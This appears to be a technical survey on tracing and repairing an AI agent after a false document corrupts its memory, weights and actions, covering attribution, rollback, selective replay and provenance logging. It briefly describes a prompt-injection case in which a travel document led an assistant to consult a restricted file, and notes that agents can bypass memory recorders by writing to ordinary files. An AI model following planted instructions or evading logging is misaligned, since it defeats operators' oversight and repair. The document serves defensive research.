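Suppose a purchasing agent that learns this way receives a false report of a failed delivery from supplier B. It then orders from B less often, so it collects few reports of B's good deliveries. An investigator could remove the false report and retrain the agent on the rest of the log, which would still contain hardly any orders from B. The result might be very different if the agent collected new data after the removal.

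*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that replaying fixed logs can't in general show what would have happened if the learner had collected new data. In one of Rege's examples, replaying the logs and collecting new data give opposite answers about whether an observation helped or harmed. Logs are enough to recover an observation's effect if the learner affects future data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the original learner sometimes took the actions that the altered learner would take. To meet these conditions, an operator has to save the action probabilities during training.

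Existing methods mostly address narrower questions. Hu and colleagues' 2025 method measures how episodes affect the model within one round of training. *RL-IF* (2026) extends the estimate over several rounds and separates an episode's effect on learning from its effect on the data collected later. *D'BEAST* (2026) traces a driving agent's decisions to bad experiences in its training log. Its software replays the log exactly and can remove either a whole update or only the penalty for the bad event. *TREX* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which researchers train smaller agents without particular episodes and compare their behaviour.

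Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and a planted behaviour. Early in training, the software gave a bonus to some rollouts in which the model produced a nonsense code word, so Nautiyal knew which rollouts had reinforced it. Several gradient-based methods then tried to find them. As a control, Nautiyal ranked training steps by the size of their gradients alone, with no information about the behaviour. The table gives the precision of each ranking in three training runs:

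| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The methods looked more than four times better than chance, but they were mostly detecting which steps had changed the model at all. No method did much better than chance among the early steps that did change it.

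Scoring individual rollouts gave unstable results. After adjustment for text fluency, the main method ranked a rollout with the code word above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs (chance is 50%). With newly generated rollouts from the second model, the rate fell from 62% to 53%. An operator who tried the method once could have concluded either that it worked or that it didn't.

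Retraining gave a clearer result. In a closely matched earlier set-up, Nautiyal removed the rewarded rollouts and retrained the model, which reduced the rate of the code word by 15–35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

### Repairing both the weights and the store

A company that finds the bad training examples still has to repair both the model's weights and the memory store, because each can preserve the same false information. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a company repairs only one of them. Their system also repairs stored summaries and procedures, but this experiment concerned ToolLLaMA-7B, a model fine-tuned with LoRA to use software tools. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

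After declaring some source information invalid, the researchers used provenance records, not influence functions, to divide the training examples into those to forget and those to keep. They repaired the weights with LUNE, a method that fine-tunes the model on negative examples. To repair the store, they withdrew everything derived from the invalid source and put back only replacements that passed their checks. They report three main measures:

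- **Stale use** is the share of later action records that use invalidated information.
- **Forget-set suppression** measures how far the model has lost what it learned from the examples to forget.
- **Task change** is a penalty for tasks that rely on affected items. An item costs a full point if it has no approved replacement and another half point if its old version remains visible. The total is divided by the number of affected items in the task.

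For example, suppose a task uses four affected items, and one of them has no replacement and remains visible. The task then scores 1 − 1.5/4 = 0.625, a loss of 37.5 points. The reported figure averages these losses over all tasks, including those that use no affected items.

| Repair | Stale use | Forget-set suppression | Task change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% | −7.42 |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% | −3.00 |
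| Store only | 0% | 12.5% | −5.22 |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% | −1.86 |

Repairing the weights left most of the stale use in place because the agent could still read the old items. Removing those items from the store reduced stale use to zero, but the model kept nearly all of what it had learned. This suggests that the stale-use measure doesn't count information the model recalls from its weights, so an operator who monitored only stale use would think the repair was complete.

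The zeros depend on complete provenance records, which the experiment assumed. Task change is also calculated from which items were repaired, not from how many tasks the agent completed, so it is weak evidence of how well the repaired agent works.

Zhao and colleagues also compared LUNE with full retraining on the examples to keep. Retraining reached 91.8% suppression, compared with 86.4% for LUNE, and 92.5% of the repaired skills passed the checks, compared with 84.9% for LUNE. Retraining took 8.4 times as much computation, which may be practical for a small fine-tuned model. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that LUNE completely erases the information from the weights.

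## Repairing what the corrupted input affected

An operator who has traced what document D affected still has to decide what to delete, what to rebuild and what to leave alone. The simplest repairs need little of the trace, but they discard the most work that was still sound.

### Resetting the store or rolling it back

A full reset clears D's influence from the agent's memory, along with everything else the agent has learned. Wang, Yu and colleagues tried it on 150 tasks in which a faulty memory had led to a wrong answer. The agent then answered only 40.7% of them correctly, because a reset also removes the sound memories that such tasks need.

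A rollback restores the memory to an earlier state, so it keeps what the agent had learned before the corruption. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this for agents that run on Google's Agent Development Kit. The system saves a snapshot of the whole memory every time the agent writes to it. A rollback restores one snapshot and deletes all later versions. In the purchasing case, the operator would restore the snapshot from just before the agent wrote m1. This would remove m1 and m2, but also every sound memory from the weeks since.

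An operator who has found m1 can select the right snapshot by its version number. A user can also describe the snapshot in words, for instance by asking to go back to before a certain conversation, and ChronoMem then searches short descriptions of what changed in each version. It chose the right version for only 20.5% of such requests on one benchmark and 33.4% on another, so the user should confirm the choice before ChronoMem deletes anything.

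Rolling back a model's memory works better than telling the model to ignore what it learned later. Su and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about an earlier point in long conversations. Its F1 score was 36.1% after ChronoMem restored a snapshot, and 2.3% when they left the memory unchanged and only told the model to answer as if its memory had been rolled back.

A rollback can also erase the discovery that D is false. If D is still in the document collection, the agent may then reread it and write m1 again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that undo their own failed attempts at a task. Its method stores lessons from the failed attempt in a separate memory that the rollback leaves alone. The agent treats observations from that attempt only as history to recheck, because the rollback may have undone the actions that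 made them true. For the purchasing agent, the separate memory would record that D is false. The operator should also put D in *quarantine*, which keeps it for investigators but makes it unavailable to the agent.

### Deleting descendants and rerunning the writes

Deleting only D's descendants spares unrelated memories, however recent they are. But a descendant may also contain sound information. Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes an assistant that read a malicious travel document. The document told it to consult a restricted file whenever someone asked about reimbursements. The assistant saved this instruction as a note and also saved the harmless fact that contractors can claim up to $45 a day for meals.

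Uyar's method, an example of *selective replay*, tries to get such facts back:

1. The software revokes every stored item that descends from the suspicious one.
2. It reruns only the steps that wrote affected memories, leaving out the revoked inputs or replacing them with rebuilt ones.
3. If it can't clean the inputs to one of these steps, it restores an earlier checkpoint and reruns everything that followed.

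In the travel case, the software revoked four items and reran two writes. The assistant went back to consulting the public travel policy and still had the meal limit.

Uyar compared this with simpler repairs on two kinds of memory. A *retrieval memory* holds separate entries that the agent searches, while a *rolling summary* is a single text that the agent keeps rewriting. The table shows the results for attacks with explicit instructions. The score for sound facts comes from a later session that depended on those facts. It was the same for both kinds of memory.

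| Repair | Attack still works | Score for sound facts | Model calls, retrieval memory | Model calls, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the root | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Full reset | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete all descendants | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback, then rerun everything since | No | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

On retrieval memory, selective replay kept as much sound information as rollback but used 9 model calls after detection instead of 17. Runs without repair took 8 calls, so selective replay added one call and rollback added nine. On rolling summaries, selective replay always fell back to a full rollback and saved no calls, probably because each summary builds on the one before, which leaves few clean inputs to work from.

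The test was small, with eight series of tasks and simple fixed rules in place of the language model. Uyar then tried selective replay with a real model, Qwen2.5 14B, on two of the series with retrieval memory. It worked in all six runs, but Uyar reports that live runs with rolling summaries were less stable. In every test, the software received the suspicious item's identity in advance.

Uyar also proves that the repaired memory doesn't depend on the corrupted items, provided four conditions hold. All influence between sessions must pass through recorded items, the records must be complete, the list of roots must include every corrupted item, and rerunning a step on the same inputs must always give the same output, which is often not the case with language models.

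### Dependency-guided rollback

Some descendants don't need rebuilding because they have other support. Wang, Yu and colleagues developed a repair that looks for this support before it reruns anything:

1. The software builds a graph from identifiers that the runtime saved with each step, such as the memories a claim cited and the memories a step wrote.
2. It starts from the faulty memory, or from the step that wrote it if the log includes that step, and follows the links forward to find everything that may be affected.
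3. It checks each affected claim, plan, answer and memory write for support. The item stays if it cites at least one source outside the affected set. The user's request doesn't count, because it prompts a step without verifying anything. A tool call stays if the plan behind it stays.
4. It deletes the faulty memories, marks the unsupported steps as invalid and selects those that could have affected the final answer.
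5. It reruns the selected steps in their original order with the repaired memory, including tool calls where necessary, and always generates a new final answer.

In one test case, a false memory listed a product at $88.67 in store C, so the agent recommended store B at $66.95. The repair deleted the memory and reran the price comparison, which returned $63.99 for store C. The agent then recommended store C. None of the other methods in the test fixed this case, and some deleted the false price without getting the correct one.

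The 150 cases cover shopping, travel and customer support. The researchers planted every fault and told the repair software which memories were faulty. After each successful repair, they also loaded the repaired store into a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request. The failure *recurred* if the agent got it wrong again. The table gives results for GPT-4o:

| Repair | Correct answer after repair | Failure recurred | Steps rerun | Model calls |
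|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 21.7% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 5.7 |
| The same, but rerunning most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 75.5% | 24.0 |

Dependency-guided rollback fixed more answers with fewer calls than model-planned repair, but the failures came back more than twice as often. Rerunning most of the steps largely prevented this but took about four times as many calls.

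Outdated memories caused most of the recurrences. After a successful repair, the failure recurred in 78.1% of cases with an outdated memory and in none of the cases with a maliciously altered one. The researchers had created the outdated memories by making an update fail, so the old fact stayed in the store and the new one was missing. Deleting the old fact doesn't supply the new one, which may explain why a fresh agent often failed again. An operator who removes an outdated memory should check that the store contains the current fact.

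The comparison changed with newer models. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, dependency-guided rollback fixed about as many answers as the model-planned repair (73.3% against 74.0%), and failures recurred slightly less often (9.1% against 10.8%). With Qwen3.6 27B, dependency-guided rollback did better on both measures. Each configuration ran only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

The experiment provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories such as m2. It included 143 derived memories that might have needed removal. The check found support for 141 of them, and the repair didn't quarantine any. The repair's results therefore come mainly from deleting memories already known to be faulty and rerunning steps.

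### Joint support and alternative support

The number of supported memories is high partly because the check is lenient. Wang, Yu and colleagues give the example of a travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget. If the plan cites one unaffected source, the check keeps the whole plan, even if that source supports only the destination. The check treats the sources as alternatives (*a* + *b* in the notation of provenance semirings), when the plan may need several of them together (*a*·*b*).

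The same thing could happen in the purchasing case. Suppose the plan behind order o1 cites claim c1 (that B is ineligible) and A's price list. The check keeps the plan and the order because the price list is unaffected, even though A's price list is no reason to exclude B.

Memory m2 could stay in use for a different reason. Even when a derived memory has no other support, the software quarantines it only if it repeats a number, identifier, date or status term that appears in the faulty memory but in no clean one. Memory m2, "Prefer A", repeats nothing from "B's safety certificate has expired", so it would stay in use unless the software reran the step that wrote it.

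Removing the support check altogether raised the share of correct answers from 85.3% to 88.0%. But it also reduced the share of sound memories kept from 100% to 98.6% and raised the number of model calls from 5.7 to 6.5. An operator repairing a few important decisions might reasonably accept these drawbacks.

In the 1970s, AI researchers worked on a stricter approach called a *truth maintenance system*, which records a program's reasons for its beliefs and revises the beliefs when a reason fails. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) showed how such a system can update beliefs without starting again and identify the assumptions behind any one of them. The best-known account is Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979).

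In these systems, each belief has one or more *justifications*. A justification lists beliefs that must hold and sometimes beliefs that must not. The program keeps a belief only while every condition in at least one of its justifications is met, and a chain of justifications may not loop back on itself. The travel plan would have one justification containing both sources, so losing the budget source would remove the plan.

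Like derivation trees in a database, the rule against loops removes notes that are supported only by each other. Wang, Yu and colleagues' check has a similar safeguard, since it keeps an affected claim or plan only if evidence from outside the affected set supports it.

The list of beliefs that must not hold is useful for finding omissions. A truth maintenance system could represent B's eligibility like this:

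| Belief | Must hold | Must not hold |
|---|---|---|
| B's certificate has expired | Document D is reliable | |
| B is eligible | B is an approved supplier | B's certificate has expired |

As long as the program accepts D, it concludes that the certificate has expired and so doesn't conclude that B is eligible. When the operator withdraws D, the conclusion that the certificate has expired loses its only justification, and the program again concludes that B is eligible, even if nobody noticed that B was missing from the shortlist.

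De Kleer's version, described in *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986), labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that would support it, much like the minimal witnesses of a database row. When an assumption fails, the program can immediately identify which beliefs still have support, without retracing the chain of reasons.

A truth maintenance system gets each justification from the program that made the inference, but a language model can only describe its reasons, and the description may be wrong. Instead of relying on that description, an operator could have a second model check whether the remaining sources support every part of a claim. This would be easier if the agent saved the destination and the budget as separate claims. The second model can also make mistakes, but it would at least catch a plan whose only remaining source contains no information about the budget.

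### Withdrawing everything first

MemoRepair, the system Zhao and colleagues also used to repair a model's weights, is built on the opposite assumption. It withdraws everything derived from the invalid source before repairing any of it. Their repairs took about half as long without this step, but the agent could use every stale item in the meantime.

A withdrawn item can return only as a new version. MemoRepair recomputes a saved tool result if it can repeat the calculation, and it regenerates summaries and skills from the sources that are still valid. If those sources aren't sufficient, the item stays withdrawn. Before the agent can use a new version, it must pass tests that cover more than format. A format test alone passed 88.6% of bad replacements and a test of task performance alone passed 29.8%, while the full set of tests passed none.

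Rebuilding everything can be expensive, so MemoRepair chooses which items are worth the cost. Each item *i* has a value *w*ᵢ and a repair cost *c*ᵢ, and a number λ sets how heavily cost counts. MemoRepair chooses the items that maximise

Σ (*w*ᵢ − λ*c*ᵢ),

with the condition that it can't rebuild an item without also rebuilding any affected items that the new version needs.

Suppose the purchasing agent has three affected items, a summary of supplier records and two skills that it wrote from the summary. One skill is for drawing up shortlists and the other for comparing quotes. Let λ be 0.3, the setting that Zhao and colleagues used:

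| Item | Value | Cost | Net value | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 2 | 20 | 2 − 0.3 × 20 = −4 | Nothing |
| Shortlist skill | 6 | 10 | 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Summary |
| Quote skill | 6 | 10 | 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Summary |

Rebuilding the summary alone gives −4. Rebuilding it with one skill gives −4 + 3 = −1, so a program that evaluated the skills one at a time would reject both. Rebuilding all three items gives −4 + 3 + 3 = 2, which is the best choice.

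MemoRepair finds this answer by solving a *minimum cut* problem. Imagine a network of pipes that carries water from a source to a drain. A pipe of capacity 3 runs from the source to each skill, because each skill has a net value of 3. A pipe of capacity 4 runs from the summary to the drain, because the summary has a net value of −4. A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from each skill to the summary it needs. The task is to stop the flow by cutting pipes with the smallest total capacity:

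| Pipes cut | Total capacity | Items rebuilt | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pipes from the source | 3 + 3 = 6 | None | 0 |
| One pipe from the source and the pipe to the drain | 3 + 4 = 7 | Summary and one skill | −1 |
| The pipe to the drain | 4 | All three | 2 |

MemoRepair rebuilds the items that remain connected to the source. It never cuts an unlimited pipe, so it never selects a skill without the summary. In each row, the net value is the sum of the positive values (6) minus the capacity cut. The smallest cut therefore gives the highest net value, and standard algorithms can find it without trying every combination. In the experiments, a version that chose items greedily by value and cost restored fewer items at a higher cost in all six comparisons.

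Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records of agents using tools and carrying out long tasks. They deleted some sources, corrected others and changed the interfaces of some tools. Six ordinary memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, left 69.8–94.3% of the affected items available to the agent, while MemoRepair left 0%. The 0% follows from MemoRepair's design as long as the provenance records are complete.

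The agent also loses a lot of its memory. Of the items that MemoRepair considered for rebuilding, only 5.1–45.1% returned to use, depending on the benchmark and the kind of change. Trying to rebuild all of them would have restored slightly more (5.5–48.8%), but MemoRepair did only 57–76% as much work. More items returned after a correction than after a deletion (45.1% versus 22.4% in the tool-use tests, and 33.1% versus 5.1% in the long tasks). The manufacturer should therefore give the repair software B's valid certificate instead of only deleting D.

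### Effects outside the agent

Deleting m1 doesn't cancel order o1. *Revisable by Design* makes the general point that an operator can always roll back an agent's context, but can roll back the outside world only for some actions. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Someone recorded its earlier state in full.
- The person or agent making the repair can put that state back without anyone else's help.
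- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

They also sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 tools that do more than read data, 115 are in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 placed the tool in a less reversible class.

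Even when an operator can reverse an effect, doing so may erase sound work built on it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another user then changed it further. Restoring the original file erased the user's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the agent and user had edited different paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a separate decision. In another experiment, removing a database table the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had at the start, but also erased a row someone had added later.

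When the operator cannot restore the original state exactly, they can take a compensating action, such as requesting a refund for a payment. Database researchers introduced *sagas* in 1987 to organise such actions. A saga divides a long job into short transactions and pairs each one with an operation that offsets it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate agent to undo.

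*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) identifies a risk in SagaLLM's reliance on a language model to find the inputs for each compensating action. If the model supplied the wrong order number, for example, it could cancel a sound order. Sagas also usually reverse a job soon after it fails, while D's effects are scattered among weeks of good purchases. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with others that were working at the same time. It recommends deciding in advance which actions an operator can compensate for and requiring explicit authorisation for the rest.

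The repair can cause new outside effects. According to *Always-On Agents*, when an operator restores an agent to an earlier state and runs it again, the agent may word a payment request slightly differently, so the payment service treats it as a new request and pays twice. The software can prevent this by recording the results of irreversible actions and giving the agent the saved result during replay instead of repeating the action. If the purchasing agent chooses B during the replay, the software has no saved result to give it, so it should stop and let a person decide whether to place the order.

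A repair can't make people forget a false statement they have already read, so the operator has to send them a correction. If the agent told the manufacturer's quality team that B's certificate had expired, the team may have removed B from its own list. The correction has to identify the false statement and give the right expiry date and the time of the original message, so that recipients can check what they did in the meantime. If another agent received the message, it may have stored the contents in its memory, and deleting the message wouldn't remove them. That agent's operator needs to carry out a separate repair with the message as the root.

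Few systems offer any of these repairs. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* provide some form of rollback. Some of these only restore stored facts or reverse unfinished jobs, so even fewer can undo a completed payment. Rollback may be even rarer in agent research as a whole, because the survey's searches targeted work on recovery. None of the 27 works reports how often recovery from corruption succeeds or what resources it requires, but the later tests by Wang, Yu and colleagues report both.

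### Repairing the purchasing agent

The manufacturer first stops the agent from placing orders and withdraws D, m1 and m2. It then works through everything that D may have affected:

| Item | Repair |
|---|---|
| Document D | Quarantine it and add B's valid certificate |
| m1, "certificate has expired" | Replace it with the correct expiry date |
| c1, B dropped from the shortlist | Draw up the shortlist again with B eligible |
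| m2, "prefer A" | Restore a preference only if other evidence supports it |
| o1, first order from A | Compare A's price with B's price at the time |
| o2, part that B never stocked | Keep the order |
| Quote never requested from B | Request one before the next order |
| Messages about B's certificate | Send a correction to everyone who received one |

For m2, the software reruns the step that wrote the summary, using the corrected memory and the delivery records. If those records show that A delivers faster, the agent may write a narrower preference, such as "choose A for urgent parts". If the agent writes no preference this time, m2 stays out of use.

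The parts from o1 have already arrived. If A charged $12 each and B's price list from that week shows $9, the manufacturer overpaid by $3 a part. Returning the parts makes sense only if the factory hasn't used them, can wait for B to deliver and would pay less than $3 a part to return them. Otherwise, the manufacturer keeps them and records the loss. It has no claim against A, which sold the parts at its normal price.

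Before letting the agent buy again, the manufacturer loads the repaired store into a fresh session and asks for a shortlist for a part that both suppliers stock. It repeats this several times because the model's output varies. If B is often missing from the shortlist, the store probably still contains something that came from D.

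## What an agent has to log for recovery to be possible

To repair the purchasing agent's mistakes, the manufacturer needed the text that had been in the model's context window, A's order number, and B's price list from the week of the order. It had them only because someone had saved them weeks earlier, when document D looked like any other document. Nobody can tell in advance which input will turn out to be false, so the runtime has to keep the same record for every step.

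### Working back from the questions

Each field in the record should help an investigator answer a question that comes up during tracing or repair:

| Question | What the runtime has to save |
|---|---|
| Which steps had D in view? | The exact context of every model call, with an identifier and version for each item |
| What came from D? | The parents of every memory, summary and message |
| Would the agent have acted differently without D? | Model version, settings, sampling seed, tool results and the state of the memory store |
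| Does anything else support the result? | The content, source and date of each item |
| What did the agent fail to do? | Items that a search found but the agent didn't use, and the options open to the agent |
| How can the operator restore the agent's state? | Earlier versions of every memory and file |
| What has left the system? | The recipient and outside identifier of each effect, and a way to offset it |

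Ordinary logs mostly cover model calls and tool calls, but text also changes between those calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends a record at each of eight points where an agent's software moves information: when the agent observes something, assembles a context, compacts its history, writes a memory, merges memories, acts, rolls back or delegates work. A record of compaction, for example, would show which of the user's instructions the summary left out.

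To record exposure, the runtime has to save the whole assembled context. The user's request doesn't include D, which arrived in a tool result, or m1, which later arrived from memory. Every item needs a version number as well as a name, because agents edit their memory files.

Even a full copy of the text can omit some of what the agent was exposed to. A model server often keeps a cache of intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which an agent abandoned a line of work and the software removed it from the prompt, but the server kept the cache. The leftover cache changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. The record should therefore include the server's cache and session identifiers, or a note that the provider doesn't reveal them. Shah and Kathrotia expect the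 problem mainly on servers that keep a session's state between calls.

The repair system that Wang, Yu and colleagues built records lineage compactly. Each memory record names the older memories it came from, the memory it replaced and the step that last changed it. Each step record lists the items the step used and the memories it produced. In their agent, the model itself identifies the items it used. If that list looks incomplete, an operator who also saved the context of each call can trace by exposure instead, treating everything in the context as a possible influence.

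To replay a run with a memory removed, the investigator needs the state of the whole memory store, not only the memories that the agent retrieved. If the search returns five memories and the investigator removes one, a sixth takes its place, and only the full store shows which one. If the agent also searches a document collection, the investigator needs its full index for the same reason. A logged random seed is less useful with a hosted model, whose output can vary even when every setting is the same.

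**Unused items and options.** If the runtime also saves the identifiers and scores of the fifteen search results ranked just below those the agent received, an investigator can see which passages D displaced. Where possible, the list of options open to the agent should come from ordinary software. For example, a database query can list the approved suppliers for a part, which is more reliable evidence than the model's account of what it considered.

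### A record for order o1

Suppose the agent placed order o1 at step 16 of the 20-step session described earlier. A short record of that step could look like this:

```
step:               16, 3 September 2026, 10:14:07 UTC
previous record:    step 15, hash 9f2c41...
model:              exact version, temperature 0.7, seed 4471
software version:   3.8.1
context:            system_prompt v12, task v1, D v1, m1 v1,
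                    c1 v1, shortlist v1, stock_A v1, prices_A v31
context hash:       b07e92...
memory store:       version 208
found, not loaded:  delivery_record_B v3 (rank 6)
approved suppliers: A, B
contacted:          A
request number:     5521 (saved before sending)
action:             order 100 of part P-118 from A at $12.00
result:             accepted, A's order number 77310
to offset:          cancel 77310 by 5 September, then return parts
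```

The identifiers point to full texts in a separate store. An investigator who looks up D finds this step at once, because D is in the context list. The investigator can also find the quote that the agent never requested by comparing the approved suppliers with the suppliers contacted. The context hash, a short code computed from the complete text, lets the investigator check that a reconstructed context matches the original exactly.

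The runtime saves the request number before it sends the order. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime built around a permanent log, explains that this sequence matters because software can crash between performing an action and recording its result. If that happened here, the log would show request 5521 without a result. The manufacturer could then ask A whether it had received the request, instead of assuming that the order failed or placing it twice.

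The last line saves time during repair, because A's cancellation deadline may be easy to find on the day of the order but hard to find months later. Knowing the deadline also helps the operator decide which effects to deal with first.

### What happens when links are missing

A small share of missing links can leave much of the damage in place. Zhao and colleagues tested this by dropping links from the provenance graph that MemoRepair uses to decide what to withdraw. They then measured how many of the affected items the agent could still use after the repair:

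| Links lost | Affected items still in service | Chance that a chain of 19 links breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The last column is a separate calculation that helps to explain the results. A forward search reaches an item only if every link on the way from the root survives. If the log loses each link with probability *p*, independently of the others, a chain of 19 links breaks with probability

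1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁹.

This comes within three percentage points of all four results. The number 19 is a fitted value, since nobody measured the chains, and a real graph contains both short and long ones.

The formula also gives a rough target for a log. To lose at most 1% of the items at the end of a 19-link chain, the runtime can miss only about one link in 1,900. For a four-link chain, it can miss about one in 400. A second route to the same item reduces the loss. If the log misses 1% of links, a single 19-link chain breaks about 17.4% of the time, but two separate chains of that length both break only about 3% of the time (0.174²). This is a good reason to save both the context of each call and the parents of each memory, even though the two overlap.

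Real losses are unlikely to be independent, however. A recorder that crashes may lose a whole session. An agent with command-line access can write a note to an ordinary file and read it back later, bypassing any recorder attached to its memory tool. Shah and Kathrotia leave such unlogged routes as an open problem. The runtime could catch some of them by checking, before each model call, that every piece of text in the context matches a logged item. It should log any unmatched text as a separate item of unknown origin, so that an investigator can see where the log is incomplete.

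Shah and Kathrotia also tested which fields matter most for finding where a fault began. They ran 120 agent tasks with planted faults of six kinds, such as a summary that dropped a user's constraint or an approval that the software used again after a rollback. They then traced each fault backward with different versions of the log:

| Log | Correct step found |
|---|---|
| Full record | 98.3% |
| Without the summary comparisons | 83.3% |
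| Without approval and cache identifiers | 65.0% |
| Without lineage | 48.3% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Standard monitoring data for AI systems | 10.8% |

The same researchers designed the log format and chose the faults, so the gap between their log and the ordinary ones may be smaller in practice. The comparison between the log's fields is more informative. Removing lineage did the most harm, although this test involved tracing backward from a known failure, which usually needs fewer links than finding everything D affected.

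Some tasks tolerate the loss of more records. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which a shared store of company data needed 75–90% of its lineage records to block the leaks its developers had measured. An operator should therefore test the log on the kind of repair it is meant to support, for instance by planting a harmless false document and checking whether a forward search finds every memory derived from it.

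### How much storage the record takes

Suppose an agent makes 200 model calls a day with 50,000 tokens of context in each, and a token takes about 4 bytes as text. Saving a full copy of every context then takes 200 × 50,000 × 4 bytes = 40 MB a day. But most of each context repeats the one before it. If each call adds only 2,000 new tokens, the runtime can save those and refer to the rest by identifier:

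| Method | Per call | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of every context | 200 KB | 40 MB | 14.6 GB |
| New text only | 8 KB | 1.6 MB | 0.6 GB |

If a context contains 100 items and each reference takes 32 bytes, the references add 0.64 MB a day. Either method takes little storage for one agent, far less than Retro's logs. The difference would matter to a company with 10,000 such agents, since full copies would take 400 GB a day and new text only 16 GB.

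Agent developers have tried both approaches. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that writes one record per model or tool call. Each model call's record includes the request messages, settings, tool descriptions and response, so an investigator can read it without assembling anything. In *L3M*, the software keeps one record of each fact and rebuilds the model's context from these records when needed. This saves space, but the result depends on the software as well as the log. An operator who updates the software has to keep the old version, because the new one may produce a different context from the same records.

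Saving only new text also makes each loss more damaging. If the runtime loses its only copy of a price list, every context that contained the list will have a gap. The operator should therefore back up the item store at least as carefully as the log.

The other fields are small. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, without the full texts they pointed to, so a thousand take about half a megabyte. Writing a record added 12–22 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds and 82 microseconds for the eighth, compaction, far less than a model call takes. Screenshots are the main exception. Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes per thousand records for an agent that works from a screen. The log has to store the screenshots themselves, because the page or window has since changed and the software can't fetch them again. Saving only what changed between screenshots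 reduces the total.

### What OpenTelemetry and agent frameworks record

Many operators already send monitoring data in the OpenTelemetry format, whose conventions for generative AI give common names to facts about model calls. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the available fields, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an older page, gives the rules for recording a model call. Together they cover some of what recovery requires:

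| Need | Available field | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context | Input messages, system instructions, tool definitions | Optional, and the software may shorten the messages |
| Search results | Identifier and score of each document | No required version number |
| Replay settings | Model requested, model used, temperature, seed | No state of the memory store |
| Tool results | Arguments, result and call identifier | No way to offset the effect |
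| Parents of a memory | None | The whole field |

The default settings are the biggest obstacle. Under the older page's rules, recording software must supply the operation type and provider name, but it includes the messages only if the operator opts in. OpenTelemetry warns that messages probably contain personal information. An operator who never changed the defaults would know that the purchasing agent called a model at 10:14, and perhaps how many tokens it used, but not that D was in the context.

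The conventions are also still changing. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post by the software vendor TrueFoundry, the repository had no official release on 21 August and still marked the conventions as under development. The conventions now cover memory operations, but Shah and Kathrotia found that they still leave out the lineage of merged memories and the source labels of items in the context. Operators can add their own fields for this information.

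Different products may also store the same fact under different names. *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a post on a forum for users of Vercel's developer tools, reports that Vercel's AI toolkit saved messages as plain strings under its own field names, so other monitoring tools needed an adapter to read them. An investigator tracing a false message between two agents built with different toolkits would have the same problem, so operators should agree on item identifiers before connecting the agents.

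Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of their records to save money. A sample of one in ten may be enough to measure how fast an agent responds, but it would break nearly every chain of dependencies. The records used for recovery need a separate setting that keeps all of them.

Some research systems come closer to a log that makes recovery possible. *AgentRewind* saves the agent files it tracks before and after each call, so an operator can restore those files but no others. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a runtime that can rebuild all of its state by replaying append-only files. An investigator can trace any stored fact to the cycle of work that created it. The log arranges these cycles in a tree that shows which cycle started each tool call or sub-agent. A forward search needs a different relation, because the cycle that wrote m2 did not start the cycle that read it weeks later.

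### What the model provider controls

Companies that host models keep customers' requests for limited periods, and some customers arrange for nothing to be kept. An operator that uses a hosted model should therefore save its own copy of each request and response at the time, rather than rely on the provider's.

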